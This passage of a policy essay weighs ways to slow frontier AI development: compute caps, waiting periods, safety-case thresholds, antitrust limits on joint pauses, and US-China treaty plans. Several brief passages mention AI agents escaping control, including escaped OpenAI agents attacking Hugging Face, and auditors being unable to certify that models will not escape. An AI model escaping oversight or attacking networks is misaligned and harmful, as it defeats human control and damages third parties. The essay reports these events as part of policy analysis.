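4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

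The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

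The signatories include every company needed to use the whole American lead over China, but none of them agreed to limit its speed. Auditors assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), so a company whose controls were weak by design could pass. The accord would help a slowdown mainly by giving each company an outside auditor who could later check a limit on speed if the companies or the government adopted one.

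### Three ways to set the pace

Leicht expects the US government to attempt some kind of pacing before long, and warns that policymakers will choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. The main candidates are caps on the computing power used for AI research, waiting periods, and safety requirements that a company must meet before it goes further.

| Method | What auditors check | When it slows a company down | Main weakness |
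|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power for research | What the chips are doing | From the day it starts | Some work improves both capability and safety |
| Waiting period | Which models help with research | After each new model | Research continues with the older models |
| Safety requirement | Whether the company can show that a model is safe enough | When a model becomes dangerous | Nobody has a reliable way to judge |

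#### How a cap would work

The AI Futures Project has worked out the cap in the most detail. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, including the type of work, the user and the hours. The company would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, then publish each category's share for an independent auditor to verify. Work that improves both capability and safety would count as capability research. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its computing power. Most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51% of the total, while research that adds little capability rises from 4% to 11%.

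Larsen and Dean acknowledge that sorting the jobs would cause many disputes. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a way to avoid most of them. Companies would have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety work, and publish the code and results of the safety work, with few exceptions. The auditor would not have to decide whether a project was about safety, because a company that used its 25% for capability research would be giving its rivals the results.

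However, a company with twice as many chips as a rival can still do twice as much research under the same 15% cap. A percentage cap therefore tends to preserve the advantage of whichever company has the most computing power, which makes it more attractive to that company than to the others.

#### Why the AI Futures Project prefers caps

The AI Futures Project also favors waiting periods, but wants longer ones than Amodei does. It disagrees with him most sharply about safety requirements. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control, and must halt if it fails to do so.

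Westover thinks such a system would act too late. Even if auditors could tell exactly when a model became too dangerous to deploy, thieves might already have stolen the methods for building it. Companies might also fail to stop as quickly as they planned.

According to Westover, nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while the industry pressed them to approve. Companies would probably carry on as before, now with the auditors' approval. Without clear standards, regulators could also favour one company over another. The auditing system could even discourage companies from running the tests in which a model is most likely to misbehave.

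A last objection is that rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop once the situation is dangerous. If the company slows down now, rivals can see it giving something up, which makes it easier for them to slow down too.

The AI Futures Project is still open to safety requirements. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their best guess at the ideal system was an enforced limit on risk, but warned that it needed more preparation and could go badly under an incompetent government. Their example was a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, which would let one company run a risk of about 11% over a year. Lifland also agrees with Amodei that the government should be able to block dangerous models, because that is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

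#### Why Amodei prefers thresholds

Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. He prefers this because he thinks the danger depends heavily on developers' choices. If he is right, a cap is poorly targeted because it slows careful and careless companies equally, while his threshold holds back only companies whose safety work has fallen behind.

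It also gives companies a commercial reason to do that work, because those that satisfy the auditors can continue. This fits the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for, in which companies compete on safety. People would also keep receiving the benefits of AI, which he considers a strong reason not to halt development.

Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That is a reason to examine Amodei's argument closely, but it doesn't refute it. The more serious practical problem is that a threshold requires auditors who can recognise adequate safety, and METR took almost four months to publish its view that Anthropic's models might have passed an early-warning threshold. Three companies with a joint lead of four months could use up nearly all of it while auditors debated the first case.

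A group that wants to slow down soon should therefore start with a cap or a long waiting period, either of which can begin on a fixed date. The group could add safety requirements as auditors learn to apply them, and relax the cap for companies that meet them.

### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Any of these methods would limit what competitors produce, and American law treats agreements to do that as among the most serious antitrust violations. Felstead (2026) explains the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm, but they condemn some kinds "per se", or automatically, whatever the reasons for them. Agreements to limit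 output are a standard example of the second group, and a joint pause looks like such an agreement.

Felstead doubts that a safety defence would succeed even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials don't.

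The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Moderate |
| The companies sign a pact with one another | High |

Felstead applies this scale to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make such a scheme effective, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that an illegal agreement existed.

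The law therefore favours the conditional pause described earlier, in which one company stops and each rival decides independently whether to follow. The company would need to be careful about asking for anything in return. If it called on rivals to promise to stop once they caught up, and they made that promise, a court might see this as an exchange of promises between competitors.

The White House accord does not solve this problem. A company can set up its own controls and hire its own auditor without restricting output, so most of what the signatories promised carries little of this risk. Using their regular meetings to agree on a speed would be much riskier. Trump's signature would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. Mascellino reports that Trump wants AI companies to police themselves, but they can't safely agree among themselves on how fast the whole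 industry moves.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the antitrust risk of a safety pause by explaining when they would judge it by the rule of reason. They could do so through the joint inquiry they have opened into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. That would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not bind state officials or private plaintiffs.

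Congress could do more by requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability. A company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors, so Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though also the least likely in the near term. The same reasoning should cover a compulsory cap or waiting period. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because they could use it to hide ordinary collusion. A narrower exemption might expire after a year and let the auditor tell competitors only whether each company was complying, not its prices or product plans.

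### Who has reason to refuse

A company just behind the leaders could gain a great deal by staying out of a joint pause. If Anthropic and OpenAI planned to stop for four months and Google, seven weeks behind, carried on at full speed, the two leaders would probably resume as soon as it caught up, less than halfway through the planned pause. Google might join, since Hassabis has said he supports the direction of Amodei's proposals, but its partners would want more assurance than his statement.

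If all the companies stop at the same capability level, a follower is less tempted to cheat, because it can catch up with the leader before it has to stop. Embedded evaluators would reduce the temptation further, because a company that expected them to report cheating within days would gain little from it. But verification works only inside companies that have agreed to it, and only if the evaluators are independent.

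The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that they would be. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that bank supervisors have power because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines, while evaluators invited by a company have no such backing. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, someone with a stake in the company's success is probably paying them. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

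METR's record at Anthropic is better than that comparison suggests, because it publicly disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold. But METR could not make the company act on that disagreement, which supports Karpf's main point that evaluators need government enforcement. Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, so he and Karpf disagree less about the goal than about whether Anthropic should have so much say in the rules.

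Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require its competitors to adopt practices it already has. His objection is a good reason for legislators to consult other people before choosing the thresholds and the auditors. But it isn't evidence against the practices, and a rule that suited none of the leading companies would be much harder to pass.

Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fears that a slowdown among the largest developers could consolidate their power while many others are trying to catch up. This seems unlikely if only the leaders stop, since smaller companies could keep improving their models and narrow the gap. The critics have a much stronger case against a legal freeze on every developer, which would leave the leaders with the best models for as long as it lasted.

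A cap could also help the leaders compete against smaller companies. In Larsen and Dean's example, the capped company has 2.7 times as much computing power for its customers as before. It could cut prices or offer much more for the same money, which would please its customers but might ruin a smaller competitor.

The usual reply to the complaint is that the rules should apply only above a threshold of computing power or capability. A small company could then keep growing until it was close to the frontier, where it would face the same limits as everyone else. The threshold has to be low enough to cover any American company that could overtake the group during the pause. Judging by the June scores, that includes at least Meta. The threshold should also be based on capability as well as computing power, because a company that distils other models may get near the frontier with far less computing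 power than the leaders used.

Such a rule would also remove the follower's temptation to stay out, since Google could not gain by staying out of a slowdown the law required. Lifland and colleagues believe the government could impose one almost immediately. But the government may be the most reluctant party. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a mandatory slowdown could hurt many voters' savings. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. On the day Trump signed the accord, he promised not to "stifle" the technology.

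## Slowing down together: China and other outside developers

A law that slowed every American developer would not apply to developers in China. If American companies stopped completely, the best Chinese developer, about six months behind, could catch up in about that time, and developers elsewhere could keep building on open-weight models. Few people in the debate dispute this. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal by researchers who want a halt that might last decades, estimates that an American pause would buy only about six months. People disagree about what the United States should do with so short a lead.

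Supporters of an AI pause usually want a mutual one, though opponents often assume they want America to stop alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, shows a supporter repeatedly proposing a mutual pause while an opponent attacks a unilateral one. Alexander also quotes several real supporters who want a mutual pause. The activist group PauseAI asks mainly for an international treaty that China would also have to sign. David Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. Alexander concludes that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. That was a little too strong by December 2026, since Lifland wants the United States to stop first, but he sees this as a way to open negotiations, not as a substitute for them.

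### What to do with a short lead

Amodei wants to slow down, but in his first essay on pacing, as summarised in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that democracies can do so only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks these projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if they avoided those risks, he says, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic adds that authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression.

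The claim about carelessness is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026, when the best-documented escapes involved American agents. The military argument doesn't depend on that claim, since a careful rival can still be dangerous. Amodei therefore rejects a halt and combines a domestic slowdown with export controls and talks with China. The last two may conflict. Export controls help preserve the lead that makes a slowdown feasible, but China could demand their removal as a condition of an agreement.

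Lifland thinks Amodei is implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small without much help from other countries. The AI Futures Project expects that making the risk that small would take far longer than the American lead would allow. It would therefore stop first, "try very hard" to negotiate an agreement with China, and resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless.

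The slowdown that Abu Baker proposes would use up only one month of a six-month lead, so it probably needs no agreement with China. But a month doesn't achieve much by itself. On Gan's pessimistic assumptions, it might lower the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points.

Parrack argues that America might safely slow down for longer because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage Parrack considers more important than a few months of research. As AI improves, more chips mean more AI researchers and more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. One objection is that China could pool its chips while American companies competed with one another. If five American companies split their country's computing power equally, each would still have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used everything China had. But companies also need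 computing power to serve customers, so they might have less than that left for research.

Critics of the race question whether a lead of months decides anything. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks what it would be leading in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A country with a higher-scoring model still needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to build drones. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something to the other that the other can't counter. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticises American policy for assuming that whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will gain "unspecified advantages". According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers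 are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of Beijing's priorities.

This criticism is persuasive for today's models but weaker for systems that can automate AI research, because a few months could then produce a much larger difference in capability. Bauschard responds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. Amodei worries about AI escaping human control, but in Bauschard's reading, his discussion of China's use of AI assumes that it will stay obedient. If the danger of losing control is serious, it counts against an American victory as well as a Chinese one.

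### Stopping first, and what happens if talks fail

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* has the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, before the United States has seriously regulated its own companies. But by August 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought it might be better to begin with domestic rules and extend them abroad. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had said much the same in a July interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. Like Lifland and colleagues, he expects an American slowdown to slow China too.

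The public might accept such a start. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

The larger difficulty is that negotiations can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the first START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. An American pause that used up a six-month lead would end long before talks like those finished. So the first agreement would have to be simple, perhaps a temporary halt to large training runs while inspectors visited the biggest data centres. Negotiators could then work on a permanent agreement without either side gaining ground.

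Kokotajlo compares the necessary cooperation to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs were in constant contact even though Soviet agents were spying on the Manhattan Project. The comparison suggests that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other. But the allies had a common enemy at their borders or in their sea lanes, and it is uncertain whether the American and Chinese governments will come to see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy.

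If the talks fail, Lifland recommends what the AI Futures Project calls Plan B, which is to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing to China while finding ways to slow China down. The delay formula used earlier suggests that most of the extra time would come from slowing China. Suppose American developers are 12 months from a dangerous system and the best Chinese developer is six months behind them, and so has 18 months of progress left. If the Americans stay just in front, the Chinese developer always has a better model to learn from and can keep its full speed. It then reaches the dangerous system in month 18, so the Americans gain six months at most. If export controls and better security cut its speed by a quarter throughout, it gets there in month 24 and the gain doubles to 12 months.

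In practice, Plan B would look a lot like what Amodei already recommends. The main difference is that the AI Futures Project wants to stop and try for an agreement before settling for Plan B.

### What a treaty would limit

The AI Futures Project names two kinds of agreement that would be worth negotiating. It calls the stricter one Plan S, after the treaty proposal that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The institute is a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under their draft, a country would limit training by the total number of calculations a run uses:

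| Kind of training | Limit (calculations) | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small new model | Up to 10²² | No approval needed | About a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
| Medium-sized new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing | Up to about two years on the same chips |
| Large new model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned | DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ |
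| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Banned | About 10 weeks on the same chips |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing goes into it, but nobody can measure a model's abilities in advance, so their proposed treaty sets a low limit on computing. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would allow exceptions for things like medical AI and self-driving cars.

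Under the treaty, 16 H100s, or their equivalent, would also be the largest group that anyone could keep outside a monitored site. A group that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to find every larger group and move it to a declared facility. They would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would watch how people used the chips, while intelligence agencies looked for hidden ones through satellite images, electricity use and whistleblowers. Someone cheating with 16 hidden H100s would have to run them continuously for about two years to reach the ceiling for a new model.

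The treaty would also ban research into more capable general AI, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability level by two-thirds each year. If that continued, after about 15 months a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without breaking the 10²⁴ limit. Eventually, people might be able to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, and no government could monitor all of those. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to check the ban partly by interviewing researchers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

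### What happens to a country that refuses

The United States and China would jointly run the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment and might face sanctions. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Scher and colleagues don't specify those means, which could include sabotage or force.

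These penalties would work best against countries that import their chips. They would be much less effective against China, which makes some of its own chips and has nuclear weapons. The treaty also can't begin without China, so if China refused to join, the United States would be left with something like Plan B. If either country joined and then openly broke the rules, the other's most realistic response might be to resume AI development.

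A treaty between the two countries alone would not last indefinitely either. Scher and colleagues think the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years unless the members enforced the limits worldwide. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties and is one of the most successful arms agreements in history, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure with superintelligence unacceptable, so their treaty would have to work better than the nuclear one.

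### The AI Futures Project's alternative

The AI Futures Project prefers a deal that would allow controlled progress. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both could audit. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would then train better models up to a ceiling that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040.

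Plan A also replaces Plan S's research ban with openness. Companies would publish how they trained their models, which would help safety researchers and make it easier for each country to see what the other was doing. Rodriguez and Cox cite Kokotajlo's estimate that the monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Supporters of Plan A worry that a complete halt would collapse before anyone had solved alignment. The START treaties lasted for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might eventually succeed, though the AI Futures Project thinks this would take more than a decade. If the deal broke down, the race could restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Kokotajlo therefore wants both sides to be able to destroy the data centres they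 build under the deal.

Plan S makes more sense if a ban could last and each more capable model adds serious danger. Plan A makes more sense if any deal is likely to be temporary and better models would help with alignment. Neither plan is likely to happen soon. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%.

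### What China would gain or lose

Beijing could see a freeze as leaving China permanently behind or as sparing it a race it expects to lose, depending on the terms. If both countries stopped on the same date, America would keep its better models, but if both could advance only to the same capability limit, China would catch up and then stay level. Alexander calls the second arrangement an enforced tie and thinks it would favour China, because China is losing the race.

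A simple illustration shows how the terms might matter. Suppose each country values winning at 1, a tie at 0.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. America has a 70% chance of winning the race. A freeze that leaves America ahead is worth 0.75 to America and 0.25 to China:

| Outcome | Value to America | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Race with no risk of catastrophe | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Race with a 20% risk of catastrophe | 0.56 | 0.24 |
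| Freeze with America ahead | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Tie | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If neither government believes there is a risk of catastrophe, they can't agree to a freeze or a tie, because China prefers racing to a freeze and America prefers racing to a tie. At a 20% risk, a freeze is much better than a race for America and slightly better for China. America would accept a tie only if it put the risk above about 29%. America, the leader, may therefore be harder to persuade than China, contrary to the usual complaint that China would never agree.

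In this illustration, stopping first could also weaken America's bargaining position. If an American pause lasted until China had an equal chance of winning, a race with a 20% risk would be worth 0.4 to each country, and both would prefer a tie to racing. They could still make a deal, but America could no longer get one that kept it ahead. A pause meant to open negotiations should therefore end or become mutual well before the lead runs out.

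China may not see the contest in these terms. Brookings describes national programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. A government that cares mostly about those uses would lose relatively little from a ban on larger training runs if it could keep using existing models. It might object more to foreign inspectors in its data centres and to limits on its own chip industry.

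Fear of losing could also make China more aggressive, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned. Bauschard cites a similar warning in a 2025 report by FP Analytics, and argues that China could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window". An offer to negotiate would be safer if it came before Chinese leaders saw it that way.

### What Beijing has said

President Xi Jinping discussed AI with President Trump at the White House on September 24, 2026. According to *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (People's Daily, 2026), Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate. He wanted them to draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds like a complaint about export controls. He also said they should keep AI under human control. Trump stressed that it was important to keep talking.

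The summit produced a hotline for AI incidents. The White House announced it in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government confirmed both. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". Amodei welcomed the hotline in his November essay.

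A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If escaped American agents attacked a Chinese computer network, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But the hotline doesn't limit what anyone can build, and neither government announced a slowdown. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the countries "more durable and institutionalized".

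Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with measures to increase trust and transparency, and the hotline is one such measure. Xi's remarks are weak evidence that China would accept binding limits, since human control is an easy principle to endorse, but they are some evidence against Bessent's certainty that the Chinese would not pause. Washington could learn more by making a specific offer, such as a three-month mutual halt to training runs above a certain size, with inspections on both sides.

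### Open-weight models

Any agreement will have trouble with models whose weights are already public. Unlike a model that a company runs on its own servers, these can't be withdrawn once thousands of people have downloaded them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ calculations, the ceiling in Plan S, and many of those models have public weights. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using them, but hope the lower limit on further training will prevent major improvements.

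That limit would be hard to enforce on a small scale. Sixteen hidden H100s would take about two years to reach the treaty's ceiling for training a new model, but only about ten weeks to reach the limit for improving an existing one. A latecomer who starts with an open model gets the most expensive part of the work for free.

The chip limits would still restrict the largest models. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill about 1,400 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100s. An unmonitored group of chips could run a model that large only slowly or in a cut-down version. But developers keep finding ways to make smaller models more capable, so this protection would weaken over time unless the research ban held.

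Open releases also help countries outside an agreement catch up. Suppose the best developer in a third country is two years behind the frontier, and a Chinese company publishes a model only six months behind. The developer immediately has a model 18 months ahead of its own. It may lack the chips and skilled staff to improve that model, but the agreement's members could no longer count on a two-year lead.

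Stopping such releases would also have drawbacks. Chinese companies have built much of their international following on open models, and people who share Vitalik Buterin's concerns would see a ban as a way to keep AI under the control of a few. Plan A is meant to address part of that objection. Companies would publish their methods and make their models available worldwide, but would keep the weights of the most capable ones in monitored data centres.

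The two governments could make a limit on new open-weight releases one of the first things they negotiate. Each could easily check whether the other's companies were complying, because a release has to be public to have much effect. The limit would also be more urgent than most of the treaty's other provisions, because governments can tighten a limit on training later if they set it too high, but they can't take back a dangerous model once someone has published it.
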